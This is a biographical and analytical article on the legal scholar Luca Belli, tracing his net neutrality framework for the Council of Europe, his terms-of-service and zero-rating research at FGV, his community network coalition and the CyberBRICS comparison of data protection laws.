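# Luca Belli: his career, the Center for Technology and Society at FGV, and the CyberBRICS project

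## Doctorate in Paris and net neutrality work at the Council of Europe, 2010–2014

Luca Belli is a legal scholar who works on internet regulation. He is a professor at the Rio de Janeiro law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university. There he directs the Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV) and coordinates CyberBRICS, a project that compares the digital policies of the BRICS group of emerging economies. His career began in Europe, with a doctorate in Paris and several years of work on net neutrality, much of it for the Council of Europe.

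Internet governance means making the technical standards, rules and policies by which the internet runs. No single body does it. Engineers write the protocols, companies build and operate the networks, governments pass laws, and civil society groups speak up for users. When all of them help draft a rule, people in the field call it a multistakeholder process. The same groups discuss internet policy at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting that cannot make binding rules. Between meetings, the work continues in dynamic coalitions, voluntary groups that each take one subject and publish reports on it.

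The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. It had 47 member states in these years, including Russia and Turkey. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights hears complaints under it. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, can also make legally non-binding recommendations to the member states.

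Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic without undue discrimination, restriction or interference. A phone company that also sells mobile data has a clear motive to breach it, because customers who call through Skype over the data connection can stop paying for ordinary calls. The company also has the equipment to slow Skype down or block it. In *Protecting Human Rights through Network Neutrality*, Belli and van Bergen (2013) gave blocking Skype as their example of traffic management for an "undeniably illegitimate" purpose.

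### Training, first posts and thesis

Belli's FGV Rio Law staff profile, *Luca Belli*, lists a Master of Laws from the University of Turin and a doctorate in public law from Université Panthéon-Assas in Paris. His posts during the doctoral years are harder to date. A short biography in the December 2013 report by Belli and van Bergen describes him as a former ambassador to the IGF for the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, but gives no years. It also says he had cooperated with the Internet Society, the IGF secretariat and the Council of Europe's Internet Governance Unit over the previous three years, so these connections date back to about the end of 2010. "Cooperated" could mean anything from paid consultancy to an occasional favour.

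In 2013 Belli was a Council of Europe expert on network neutrality. On 12 June 2014 he moderated a session at EuroDIG, a yearly European meeting on internet governance. He said there that he had "recently joined" the Council's Internet Governance Unit and was still completing his PhD, according to the transcript in EuroDIG's *Neutrality across the ICT value-chain* (2014).

He defended the thesis on 19 December 2014. Gilles Guglielmi, his supervisor, sat on the jury with Geneviève Koubi of Paris 8, Oreste Pollicino of Bocconi and Cristina Sappa of Louvain. A French book version followed, with prefaces by Guglielmi and the French network pioneer Louis Pouzin. Belli (2016) announced it in April of that year in *New Book De la gouvernance à la régulation de l'Internet*.

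In *From governance to regulating the Internet*, Belli (2014) argued that standards, protocols and "design principles" have normative value, meaning that they determine what people can and cannot do, much as a statute would. One example is the end-to-end principle, which he also discussed in the 2013 report. It puts the internet's working functions in users' computers and servers at the edges of the network, and leaves the routers in between to do little except pass packets along. This design, which no parliament voted on, lets anyone launch a new application without a network owner's permission.

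He then turned to the bodies that write such rules. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages domain names and addresses. Belli remarked that lawyers usually do not know these bodies. Both let a mix of participants negotiate instruments that apply regardless of national borders. Building on this, he argued in his main thesis that the same kind of open negotiation could produce model laws, which national legislators and regulators might adopt, or at least borrow from, because the models work.

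That last step is the risky one. Networks more or less have to follow the internet's protocols, because otherwise they cannot exchange traffic with the others. Governments are under no such pressure to adopt a model law, and those that do may change it. Belli tried out the idea with a model framework on net neutrality, which he took to the Council of Europe.

### The model framework, from Strasbourg to Bali

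The Council of Europe had a position on net neutrality before Belli became its expert. On 29 September 2010, its Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration, the text of which was posted by Marsden (2010), a legal scholar of net neutrality. The ministers wanted states to consider exceptions "with great circumspection" and to justify them by overriding public interests, and they referred to Article 10 of the Convention, on freedom of expression. The Council had therefore officially linked net neutrality to Article 10 three years before Belli and van Bergen based a rule on that link.

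The Council followed up the declaration with a conference in Strasbourg on 29 and 30 May 2013. Marsden, who gave the keynote speech, reported in *Freedom of expression, the Council of Europe and net neutrality* (2013) that the organisation was now working towards soft law, meaning guidance without legal force. The digital rights association EDRi noted in *Council of Europe to step up for Net Neutrality* (2013) that the debate started from a background paper containing a model framework.

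Belli and Matthijs van Bergen had each proposed a model for the conference and merged the two afterwards. Van Bergen was a legal adviser at a Dutch firm and was writing a doctorate on net neutrality at Leiden. He had also advised Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. At EuroDIG in 2014, he said that the European Convention had inspired the Dutch net neutrality law. He probably deserves some of the credit for the framework's Article 10 design.

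Belli founded the IGF's coalition on net neutrality in the same months. At its first meeting, the chair described the coalition as an outcome of the Strasbourg conference (transcript in Internet Governance Forum, *Dynamic Coalition on Network Neutrality*, 2013). By July 2013, the coalition was inviting position papers on net neutrality and human rights (Dynamic Coalition on Network Neutrality, 2013).

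This work put the thesis into practice. Belli and van Bergen sent the merged draft to the coalition's mailing list as a "Request for Comments", the IETF's name for its own documents. Members had 30 days from 25 July to respond, then a week in September to comment on a revised text, then roughly another week for final objections. The process was a modest version of the IETF's, with about six weeks of e-mail, but it was open to anyone interested. The coalition first met in person on 25 October 2013, at the IGF in Bali, and its first yearly report included the framework. De Filippi and Belli (2013), in *Framing the Network Neutrality debate*, described the framework as a proposal that the Council of Europe initiated and the coalition elaborated. Belli and De Filippi (2014), in *Dynamic Coalition on Network Neutrality IGF 2014 Meeting*, reported on the next year's session, opened by Vint Cerf,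 one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols.

Meanwhile the Council of Europe had commissioned the two lawyers to write a full report because of concerns participants had raised in Strasbourg. The report went to the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society, where government representatives prepare the organisation's media and internet policy. The agenda in the Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2013) of the committee's December meeting lists both men as presenters of their report.

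### A rule built on Article 10

Article 10 protects the right to receive and impart information and ideas. Under its second paragraph, a state may restrict that right only if the restriction is provided for by law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Belli and van Bergen argued that the same formula fits an internet provider very well. Replacing the state with the provider and the law with the customer's contract gives a five-step test for any measure that treats some traffic differently.

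Suppose a provider slows Skype every evening. The regulator asks whether the measure singles out an application. It does, so there is an interference. Next the regulator looks for the measure in the contract, and if the customer could not have foreseen it from there, the measure is illegal and the test is over. Then comes the aim. The framework has a closed list of five:

- carrying out a law or a court order
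- protecting the security and integrity of the network, its services and users' equipment
- filtering spam, with the customer's prior consent
- doing what the customer has freely and explicitly asked for
- relieving temporary and exceptional congestion

The list does not include protecting the provider's own phone service from competition or taking money from a rival of Skype. If the provider cites congestion instead, it has to show that the problem requires a measure inside the network and that no less discriminatory measure would work. Slowing Skype would often fail this test, because the provider could instead divide capacity according to the bandwidth each subscriber has paid for, whatever the subscriber is running.

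The Convention binds states, but most internet providers are private companies. To address this, Belli and van Bergen relied mainly on positive obligations, the Strasbourg court's doctrine that a state must sometimes act to protect a right as well as refrain from violating it. They pointed out that many governments had already passed data protection and anti-discrimination laws to make other fundamental rights effective. They also cited *Özgür Gündem v. Turkey*, a case about a newspaper, and *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy*, a case about a television broadcaster, so their argument stretches the case law somewhat. Elvana Thaçi, a Council official, discussed a third judgment, also against Turkey, at EuroDIG in 2014. She said the court had treated interference with the means of transmitting information as interference with expression, but acknowledged that it "did not deal directly with the network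 neutrality".

### Why competition was not enough

Belli and van Bergen did not think competition was enough to stop European internet providers from blocking services such as Skype. They accepted that in an ideal market, the threat of customers leaving would be sufficient if providers were honest about how they managed traffic. Their evidence came from a 2012 investigation by BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, which covered markets that observers generally considered relatively competitive. At least 20% of European internet users, and possibly up to half of mobile users, had contracts that allowed the provider to restrict services such as internet calls or peer-to-peer file sharing. About 90% of the operators with file-sharing restrictions in their contracts enforced them technically. For internet calls, the figure was 56% of mobile operators.

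Part of the explanation is that few companies can afford the trenches, cables and masts that a new network requires, so a handful of firms share the market. Users are also usually unaware of the restrictions and blame the application when a call breaks up, so they have no reason to switch providers. Belli and van Bergen also argued that even in a perfect market, commercial speech may crowd out everything else if profit decides which information flows. They wrote that the right to change provider does no more for freedom online than the right to vote alone does for freedom in a democracy. In January 2012 four British operators filtered the website of Tor, a privacy tool, and a month later a mobile operator blocked the site of the advocacy group La Quadrature du Net. Competition law could probably have done little about either case, since neither site competed with a phone company.

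Marsden, a competition lawyer, was blunter at the Internet Governance Forum meeting in Bali. He said that every provider has an incentive to discriminate, whether or not it dominates its market, and that collective dominance is very difficult to prove unless someone has recorded the companies fixing prices.

The BEREC figures show that competition had not prevented restrictions, but they don't show that it never could. The framework makes some allowance for this. Belli and van Bergen would let courts and regulators give providers more latitude where competition is strong, switching is easy and transparency is good.

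### The operators' case, and the answer

ETNO, the European association of network operators, and a research consortium named ETICS argued that some services, including video streaming, internet calls, online games and e-health, tolerate delay badly and need priority delivery to work properly. Under the existing best-effort system, networks forward packets as well as they can, without guarantees. ETICS, whose three-year project cost 12.8 million euros, 8 million of it from the EU, considered this system unsustainable as traffic grew and wanted new payment models to supplement or even replace it. Telefónica complained that search engines used its network "without paying anything at all".

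Some in the coalition were also sympathetic to service classes. At the Internet Governance Forum in Bali, a panellist the chair introduced as one of the fathers of the internet, evidently Pouzin, compared a network that treats all services alike to a hospital that treats all patients alike. He said that voice, file transfer and television have different needs, and that network operators generally try to sell more bandwidth than they have. He wanted classes of service with tariffs and a guaranteed minimum in each. Belli granted that some services need managed quality, and suggested giving the controls to users instead of a central operator.

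In the report, Belli and van Bergen answered the operators chiefly with an argument about incentives. Priority is worth paying for only when the network is congested, because on a quiet network every packet arrives in time. An operator that sells priority therefore earns money from congestion, and adding capacity would make priority less valuable. Priority also works poorly when a network is severely congested, because even priority packets arrive late. Selling it across the whole internet would require competing networks to agree on which traffic goes first and probably at what price, which begins to look like a cartel.

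They also disputed the claim that traffic was growing faster than the money available to carry it. Unit costs of network equipment were falling as fast as traffic per user was rising, and forecasts put fixed-traffic growth in Western Europe at 17% a year, low by historical standards. Companies such as Facebook and YouTube already paid for their connections. If operators still would not build enough capacity, the state could commission the infrastructure by public contract, as it does with roads, then hold tenders for the right to provide neutral service on it.

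The incentive argument is persuasive, but it concerns what operators would be tempted to do, and the two authors admitted it was "by no means a certainty" that operators would refuse to invest. Partly for that reason, they rejected Marsden's suggestion to make investment compulsory. They also left providers free to charge more for faster connections and to sell guaranteed quality through "specialised services" on closed networks, so long as ordinary internet access did not suffer.

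### From the 2013 draft to the 2016 recommendation

Belli and van Bergen attached to their report a draft recommendation for the Committee of Ministers, with the model framework as its core. On 13 January 2016 the ministers adopted a recommendation on net neutrality, the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2016)1* (2016). The draft and the adopted text compare as follows.

| Provision | Draft by Belli and van Bergen, 2013 | Recommendation, 2016 |
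|---|---|---|
| Definition | Equal treatment of traffic regardless of sender, recipient, type or content | Kept, in nearly the same words |
| Test for exceptions | Necessary and proportionate to a listed aim | Kept |
| Listed aims | Law or court order; security; spam; customer's request; temporary and exceptional congestion | Order of a court or regulator; security; preventing and managing congestion |
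| Technologies | Wired and wireless alike | Kept |
| Paid priority | Only through specialised services on closed networks | Allowed as an exemption, with safeguards for users |
| Inspection of content | Packet headers only by default; data protection authority reviews anything more | Compliance with the right to privacy; review by a competent authority |
| Public internet address for each subscriber | Included | Dropped |
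| Monitoring | Regulator monitors and publishes free reports | Kept |
| Complaints | Regulator runs the procedure and can impose sanctions | Provider runs the procedure; users can also go to the authorities |

The ministers kept the draft's definition, Article 10 style of test, security exception and public monitoring, but loosened the parts that mattered most to operators. They dropped the requirement that congestion be temporary or exceptional before a provider may act on it. The draft would have confined preferential treatment to closed networks, and it required that specialised services not harm the performance, affordability or quality of internet access. The 2016 text instead applies that requirement to preferential treatment in general. The ministers also went beyond the draft in places, for instance by adding an explicit rule that providers must not discriminate against competitors'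 traffic.

The text took more than two years to pass. In December 2013 the steering committee agreed to pursue the work if the secretariat had the resources. By May 2014 the committee had its own version, printed in the Council of Europe's *Abridged meeting report* (2014), which still limited the congestion exception to "temporary or exceptional" cases, so that limit was loosened later. Thaçi hoped for adoption before the end of 2014, but the committee did not send a finalised draft to the ministers until June 2015. A footnote in the Council of Europe's *Abridged meeting report* (2015) records that Germany let the draft go forward without prejudice to the EU's own negotiations on net neutrality, and that Russia thought it inappropriate to submit the text at that stage.

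Belli can claim some credit for the result. The committee had his and van Bergen's report when it decided to continue, and the framework was almost certainly one of the drafters' sources, because some of the wording is too close for coincidence. Both texts, for example, call for "appropriate, clear, open and efficient" complaint procedures. But van Bergen wrote half of the framework, the coalition commented on it, and the appeal to Article 10 goes back to 2010. Neither the recommendation nor the press release from the Council of Europe (2016) mentions Belli. He is not on the attendance list for the May 2014 meeting, and although he joined the Internet Governance Unit at around that time, the committee's reports don't show him drafting or negotiating the later versions. The outcome gives the thesis mixed support, since governments kept language that came from open drafting on a mailing list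 but then rewrote the clauses about money.

The recommendation is not legally binding, but Kieren McCarthy of The Register, quoted in CircleID's *Council of Europe Releases Strong Net Neutrality Guidelines*, predicted that it could "almost certainly result in legislation that follows its lead" across Europe. The EU had already adopted Regulation 2015/2120 on open internet access the year before, and Agence Europe's *Council of Europe's commitment to net neutrality* (2016) described the recommendation as "following on from the European institutions".

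## Move to Rio de Janeiro and leadership of the Center for Technology and Society, from 2015

Belli had left Strasbourg by July 2015, little more than a year after he joined the Internet Governance Unit there, and was representing FGV at the Brazilian Internet Forum in Salvador. *Painel Marco Civil da Internet e Regulamentação da Neutralidade da Rede* (Santos and Heckert, 2015) lists him as the academic member of the forum's panel on net neutrality. Brazil had written the principle into law the year before, and the government was preparing the decree that would define the exceptions.

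### The centre he joined

Ronaldo Lemos, a lawyer trained in São Paulo and at Harvard, founded CTS-FGV in 2003. *Centre Highlights Brazil's Leadership In IP, Free/Open Source Issues* (New, 2006) reported that its early projects were mostly about copyright and free software. The centre ran the Brazilian arm of Creative Commons, which supplies standard licences for sharing creative work. It also gave legal support to free software projects and wanted to amend Brazilian copyright law to widen access to knowledge. Its funders were the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Initiative, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the Brazilian government.

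The centre's best-known work is on the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's internet bill of rights. The Ministry of Justice and the centre opened the drafting to online public comment in 2009. RightsCon's *Ronaldo Lemos* lists Lemos as one of the law's creators, and Minozzo (2016) reported that he led the collaborative work for seven years. As passed in 2014, the law required equal treatment of data packets and required platforms to notify users whose content they restricted. It generally made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them.

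This was close to what Belli had proposed in his thesis, that a rule be drafted in the open and then adopted by a legislature. But he arrived after the law had passed, so the credit belongs to Lemos and his colleagues. By May 2016 Lemos was directing the Institute for Technology and Society, a separate body in Rio. He created it, according to Ashoka, a network for social entrepreneurs.

The centre now works mainly on platforms, personal data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. FGV Rio Law's *Center for Technology and Society* lists projects including a review of how openly the ten most downloaded social media apps in Brazil report on their content moderation. In another project, researchers are using court decisions to build risk indicators for online shops that must comply with Brazil's data protection law. They hope insurers could use the indicators to price cover.

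### From researcher to director

In a piece on the European Parliament's net neutrality vote of October 2015, FGV described Belli as a researcher at the centre. By December 2016 he was a senior researcher leading the Internet Governance @ FGV project, and he signed a March 2017 e-mail, quoted by Oghia (2017), the same way.

Belli next became a professor at FGV's law school, probably in 2017 or 2018. His page at the Centre de Droit Public Comparé in Paris, whose newest listed publication is from 2017, describes him as a professor at the law school and senior researcher at the Center for Technology and Society. His author profile at *Internet Policy Review*, which lists books up to 2018, mentions only the professorship and his leadership of CyberBRICS. He was head of the Center for Technology and Society by May 2021. FGV Rio Law's current profile confirms that he is a professor and head of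 the center, but neither it nor any other biography gives a start date for either post.

### Fifty contracts

The centre's largest empirical study of these years examined the contracts people accept when they sign up to an online platform. Venturini, Louzada and colleagues worked on it from September 2014 to March 2016 and published it as *Terms of Service and Human Rights* (2016). Belli is the last of the six authors and one of three people who coordinated and revised the book. He was probably still in Strasbourg when the project began.

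The researchers chose 50 free platforms, mostly popular ones, with some run by non-profits for variety. They left out mobile apps. They derived 32 yes-or-no questions on freedom of expression, privacy and due process from human rights documents of the United Nations, the Inter-American system and the Council of Europe. A team in Rio and two law students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands then read the contracts separately. Besides answering yes or no, they could record that a contract did not address a question or contradicted itself.

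The majority answer won, with two exceptions. Any answer beat silence, so one coder who found a clause outvoted two who had missed it. A finding of contradiction beat everything else, even if only one coder made it. Some of the results, in numbers of platforms, were:

| Question | Yes | No | Contradictory | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the platform monitor or remove content for vague reasons? | 23 | 4 | 20 | 3 |
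| Does it notify and hear the user before removing content after a complaint? | 2 | 26 | 4 | 18 |
| Does it notify the user and allow a challenge before closing an account? | 0 | 44 | 4 | 2 |
| Does it allow anonymity or pseudonyms? | 14 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Must users give up class actions? | 13 | 0 | 2 | 35 |
| Does it impose arbitration? | 17 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| Does it dictate which courts hear disputes? | 43 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

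By contrast, 35 of the 50 explained clearly how to report someone else's content. The researchers suspected that fear of copyright and defamation lawsuits explained the imbalance. A platform may be taken to court for leaving a post up but risks little by removing it too quickly.

Even finding the contract was hard. Someone opening a YouTube account saw Google's general terms and had to look for YouTube's own terms at the bottom of the page.

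The figures for class actions, arbitration and account closure are reliable, since the coders mostly agreed on them, but others are less so. The researchers gave each platform one point if all three coders agreed and half a point if two did, then averaged the points. Agreement on whether platforms must announce changes to their terms was 63%, which could mean that all three coders agreed on only 13 of the 50 platforms. For vague grounds for removal, the book gives 46% in the results and 56% in the closing remarks, and the count of 23 platforms supports the lower figure. The study covers what platforms reserved the right to do, which may be harsher than what they did.

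The Council of Europe sponsored the study, and many of the criteria came from its own guide to internet users' rights. Jan Kleijssen, a director there, wrote in the preface that the report was a "valuable source of reference" for the organisation's work on platform liability and algorithms. The organisation repeated the sentence almost word for word in its *Terms of service and human rights* (2018). Praise from a sponsor is weak evidence of influence, but it does show that Belli kept his ties to Strasbourg after his job there ended.

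### Platforms as lawmakers, police and judges

Belli and Jamila Venturini, the study's first author, built a theory on these results in *Private ordering and the rise of terms of service as cyber-regulation* (2016). In modern states, separate bodies make the law, carry it out and judge disputes, so that each can check the others. Belli and Venturini argued that a platform holds all three powers at once. It writes the terms and can change them at will. It enforces them through software, without needing the police or a court. It can also decide how disputes are settled and make users accept that procedure when they sign up.

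Belli and Venturini rejected the usual defence of such contracts, that users agree to them. They argued that freedom of contract presupposes informed parties and that informed consent had become a legal fiction, since hardly anyone reads terms of service and those who do find them hard to understand. They also pointed out that the rules apply beyond the platform. Of the 50 contracts, 33 allowed the company to track users on other websites, and 40 allowed third parties to track them.

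They accepted that private rules are efficient and that companies had filled a gap that governments could not. They wanted companies to commit to human rights, assess the effects of their terms and algorithms, state restrictions clearly, and notify users of changes. They also wanted national regulators to be able to review at any time both the terms and the technical means of enforcing them.

The account closures fit the theory best, because there the company writes the rule, decides that a user has broken it and carries out the penalty. Arbitration is a weaker example of judicial power, since the arbitrator is at least formally separate from the company. The paper's call for regulators to inspect platforms at any time is also in tension with its concern that governments use platforms to get around constitutional limits on their own power. Belli and Venturini relied on human rights law and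 the courts to restrain regulators, which works only where courts are independent.

### Zero rating and the Minitel

Belli had meanwhile returned to net neutrality, where the dispute had moved from blocking to pricing. Under zero rating, a mobile operator exempts chosen apps from the customer's data allowance. A customer who has used up the month's data can still open WhatsApp, for example, but not a newspaper's website. Belli had objected at the Salvador panel that zero rating gave the chosen apps an unfair advantage over similar services. Alex Castro, who spoke before him for the Brazilian telecoms companies, had asked people not to confuse neutrality with business models.

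Belli makes his fullest argument in a journal article, *Net neutrality, zero rating and the Minitelisation of the internet* (Belli, 2017). A version of it opens *Net Neutrality Reloaded* (Belli, 2016), the yearly report of the IGF coalition on net neutrality. Minitel was a French network that people used in the 1990s to buy train tickets, send messages and order goods. Nobody could launch a service unless the operator chose it and the government approved it. Customers paid by the minute on their phone bills, and the operator passed part of the money to the companies behind the services.

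Internet users can publish applications as well as use them, and Belli feared that zero rating would take away their ability to publish. Under zero rating, an operator sets a low data allowance and exempts a few popular apps from it. Customers, especially poor ones, stay with those apps because everything else costs money. New apps then have to compete with services that are free to use, and the operator and a few large companies come to control what most people see. Belli called this process "Minitelisation".

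The argument depends on low data allowances, since exempting certain apps matters little to people with unlimited data. Belli cited 2016 research which found that European operators with zero-rated video sold half as much open internet access as those without it. He also doubted that operators needed the limits to manage congestion, because T-Mobile in the United States had enrolled even customers with capped plans in Binge On, which offered unlimited streaming of video, the heaviest kind of traffic.

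He did not object to every form of zero rating, and sorted the offers into four types:

- The operator exempts apps of its choice, as with Binge On.
- The company behind an app pays for the data its users consume. Belli's examples were Facebook Zero and Google Free Zone.
- A sponsor runs a platform of free apps that meet its technical rules. The best known is Facebook's Free Basics.
- A sponsor pays for a fixed amount of data that people can use for anything. Mozilla and Orange sold cheap phones in Africa with 500 megabytes a month for six months.

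Belli considered the last type fully compatible with net neutrality. He saw the first two as a problem when operators combined them with low data allowances.

Defenders of zero rating reply that it brings people online who could not otherwise afford it. Jeffrey Eisenach, an American economist whom Belli included in the same volume, had argued that it benefits consumers and can encourage investment in networks. Tim Wu, who coined the term net neutrality, wrote in the preface that zero rating does not stop anyone from reaching other content but favours established companies. Colangelo and Torti (2021), in *Offering Zero-Rated Content in the Shadow of Net Neutrality*, accepted that the practice conflicts with net neutrality but wanted regulators to investigate it case by case, because it can benefit consumers without driving out rivals. Hoskins (2019), in *Beyond 'zero sum'*, argued that regulators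 in poorer countries need to consider neutrality and access together.

Belli conceded part of this, writing that a platform like Free Basics might be a necessary and proportionate exception where public policy had failed to provide open access. He did not think it a lasting solution and worried that governments would settle for it. Much depends on whether people who start with free Facebook later move on to the open internet. He cited surveys in developing countries in which some users believed that the free application was the internet.

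The Minitel comparison fits someone who has a free platform and no data plan better than it fits a Binge On customer, who can still use a data allowance on any website. Gustavo Gindre of the Brazilian media collective Intervozes had used Minitel as a warning at the Salvador panel in 2015, with Belli sitting beside him, so the comparison was not entirely Belli's own.

### Networks that users build

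Belli saw community networks as a better way to connect people than zero rating. Local people build and run these networks themselves, often in places that commercial operators consider unprofitable.

The tenth IGF met in João Pessoa, in north-eastern Brazil, in November 2015. Participants in a workshop called "Community Networks: a Revolutionary Paradigm" agreed that such networks needed international cooperation. Belli then wrote to the IGF secretariat from his FGV address to ask for a new dynamic coalition. His letter, *Request for establishment of the IGF Dynamic Coalition on Community Connectivity (DC3)*, names as coordinators Belli, Nicolás Echániz of AlterMundi, Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change and Ritu Srivastava of the Digital Empowerment Foundation. The first members also included people from the Internet Society, the Council of Europe and guifi.net, a large community network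 in Catalonia. The members wanted to make community networks visible to policymakers, map the existing ones and collect practices that worked, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Dynamic Coalition on Community Connectivity (DC3)*.

Belli used the method he had tried on the net neutrality framework. Between July 2016 and March 2017, the IGF Dynamic Coalition on Community Connectivity drafted a declaration in the open, and on 10 March Belli sent the consolidated text to its mailing list. Members also called it the Guadalajara Declaration, after the Mexican city that hosted the 2016 IGF. The *Declaration on Community Connectivity* (2017) records that no member or subscriber opposed it, though this could mean either that they agreed or that they did not reply. Within days, the organisers of an open letter to EU policymakers, signed by more than 30 European community networks, referred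 to the declaration in their template for a press release.

The coalition's later work was more practical. In 2018 FGV, the Internet Society and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, published *The Community Network Manual*, a guide to building such networks. The coalition's 2025 volume, which Belli edited with Carlos Rey-Moreno and Senka Hadzic, is about financing. Its five papers include a typology of community initiatives, a study of their social impact and cost-effectiveness in Asia and Africa, and a proposal for a market in impact investing, where investors seek a social benefit along with a return. Officials from the Swedish and British governments' development programmes spoke at the launch at that year's IGF in Norway.

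The coalition remains small. The *Dynamic Coalition on Community Connectivity (DC3) 2025 Yearly Report* (2025) lists no activities outside the IGF and only one aim for 2026, which is to hold a workshop at the next IGF.

### What the Brazilian regulator did

The most concrete sign of influence on policy comes from Anatel, Brazil's telecoms regulator, but the evidence is weak. FGV Rio Law announced in a headline on its CyberBRICS project page that Anatel was promoting a new access model and had cited research by one of the law school's professors. The headline names neither the professor nor the model. The professor is most likely Belli, who runs the project and had edited the centre's books on community networks, but this is unconfirmed.

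Anatel's own action is better documented. The freedom of expression group Artigo 19 (2022) noted in its guide to registering a community network that Anatel created a web page in 2020 explaining what these networks are and which rules apply to them. Explaining the rules helps people who want to start a network, but it does not change the law or provide money.

In *Policy Brief and Recommendations for an Enabling Environment for Community Networks*, Labardini Inzunza and Zanolli (2021) thanked Belli as a member of their Brazilian advisory committee and Anatel's experts for their input. Both he and the regulator therefore contributed to the document within about a year of the web page, which makes it more plausible that Anatel knew his work.

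### A conference and a journal

Belli also directs CPDP LatAm, the annual Latin American edition of Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), a conference that began in Brussels. The centre can present its work to officials there. For instance, the team building risk indicators for online shops planned to discuss its results with regulators and policymakers at the conference.

FGV Rio Law also lists him as an editor of *International Data Privacy Law*, an Oxford University Press journal, but again gives no start date or description of his duties. The Federal University of Rio de Janeiro's list of his publications includes two articles in the journal, one from 2021 on data protection in Latin America during the Covid-19 pandemic and one from 2022 on data protection in the BRICS countries.

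## The CyberBRICS project, from 2018

Belli's 2022 article on data protection in the BRICS countries came out of CyberBRICS, which he started in 2018. BRICS began as a label that Jim O'Neill, an economist at Goldman Sachs, gave in 2001 to Brazil, Russia, India and China, large economies that he expected to grow fast. Their leaders held a first summit in 2009, and South Africa joined soon afterwards. The members have since created a development bank, but the group has no constitution, headquarters or permanent secretariat.

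Belli chose these countries largely because many new internet users were expected to come from them. According to CyberBRICS's *About Us*, its founders expected most growth over the next decade to be in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and the "next billion users" to be largely in the BRICS countries. Belli added in *CyberBRICS* (2021), the project's first book, that these countries' rules also affect people abroad who use their technology or trade digital services with them.

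The five governments were also writing new rules quickly. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed extensive American surveillance, including the tapping of the Brazilian president's phone. *Data Protection in the BRICS Countries* (Belli and Doneda, 2022) found that the words "digital" and "cyber" did not appear in the leaders' first joint statement in 2009, but appeared 23 times in their 2022 declaration. Yet scholars had hardly compared the five countries' digital policies. Belli and his colleagues describe CyberBRICS as the first project to do so.

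### Fellows, partners and common questions

Fellows who know a particular country do much of the work. Min Jiang of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte became a China fellow in 2019, according to the *Acknowledgments* of a book she later edited with Belli. The programme of FGV's *Webinar* on digital transformation and cybersecurity lists five other fellows, who were to report on new policies.

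The project's partners are the Higher School of Economics in Moscow; Jindal Global Law School and the Centre for Internet and Society in India; Fudan University and the University of Hong Kong; and Nelson Mandela University and Research ICT Africa in South Africa. An eleven-member advisory board suggests people to involve and comments on the research. Its members are academics and officials, including a Brazilian ambassador and a regional director of the International Telecommunication Union.

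To compare the countries, the team asks the same numbered questions about each one. For the project's online map of data protection law, the questions include how the law defines personal data, what rights it gives people, and when a company may send data abroad. As with the fifty platform contracts, the answers reveal little about enforcement.

The project's stated aims have grown. At the IGF in November 2019, Belli described a project on personal data and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *Value and regulation of personal data in the BRICS* (2019). An older description by FGV Rio Law also covers internet access and the digitisation of government. The current list keeps these subjects, with digital government under "digital transformation", and adds artificial intelligence governance and industrial policy, so the project now studies how countries build technology as well as how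 they regulate it.

### Five data protection laws and one server

The 2021 book was about cybersecurity regulation, but sovereignty was already a recurring theme. A chapter on Russia discussed the country's data and security laws in the context of the "sovereignization" of its internet. In his chapter on sovereignty, Belli argued that the BRICS countries increasingly understood that using foreign companies' free services meant giving up data and ultimately sovereignty. In *Toward a BRICS Stack*, Belli and Magalhães (2024) wrote that all five countries had become notably more concerned about cybersecurity, and that these concerns often overlapped with talk of digital sovereignty.

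In their article, Belli and Danilo Doneda, a Brazilian data protection scholar, argued that the five countries' data protection rules were converging towards "legal interoperability". Rules are legally interoperable when they are compatible enough for people and companies to operate across borders with similar rights and duties.

All five BRICS frameworks, including India's, which was still a bill, protected information about an identified or identifiable person. All let people see their data, correct it, withdraw consent, and have a company delete data it had collected with their consent. No BRICS agreement required any of this. Belli and Doneda thought the similarities probably arose because the drafters had used the same models, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Council of Europe's Convention 108, and guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

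The countries differ more in their rules on sending data abroad. Suppose an online shop has customers in all five countries and wants to keep every record on one server in São Paulo. The table gives the rules as Belli and Doneda described them in 2022.

| | Brazil | Russia | India | China | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | General Data Protection Law, 2018 | Federal Law 152-FZ, amended 2020 | Draft bill, 2021 | Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013 |
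| Must data stay in the country? | No | Yes, for citizens' data, since 2015 | A copy must; "critical" data must be processed there | Yes, unless the regulator decides otherwise | No |
| Some ways to send data abroad | Regulator approves the destination; contract clauses; consent | Regulator approves the destination; written consent | Government approves the destination, with consent | State security assessment; certification; standard contract | Adequate law, contract or company rules; consent |
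| Regulator | Under the presidency; 2022 decree to make it independent | Part of the government | Not yet created | Part of the government | Independent |

The shop could serve its Brazilian and South African customers from São Paulo, provided it had their consent or suitable contracts. In Russia it would need local servers, and the authorities could block its website if it had none. India's bill would have required a local copy of the data. Belli and Doneda's description of the Chinese law is too broad, because Article 40 requires local storage only for operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle large amounts of personal data. The requirement would apply to a large shop but might not apply to a small one.

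The five laws are more alike in what a person can ask of a company than in where the company can keep the data. That weakens the case for interoperability, which Belli and Doneda expected to lower the cost of trade. They acknowledged "convergence and divergence" on data transfers. The Indian column is out of date because India passed a different law in 2023.

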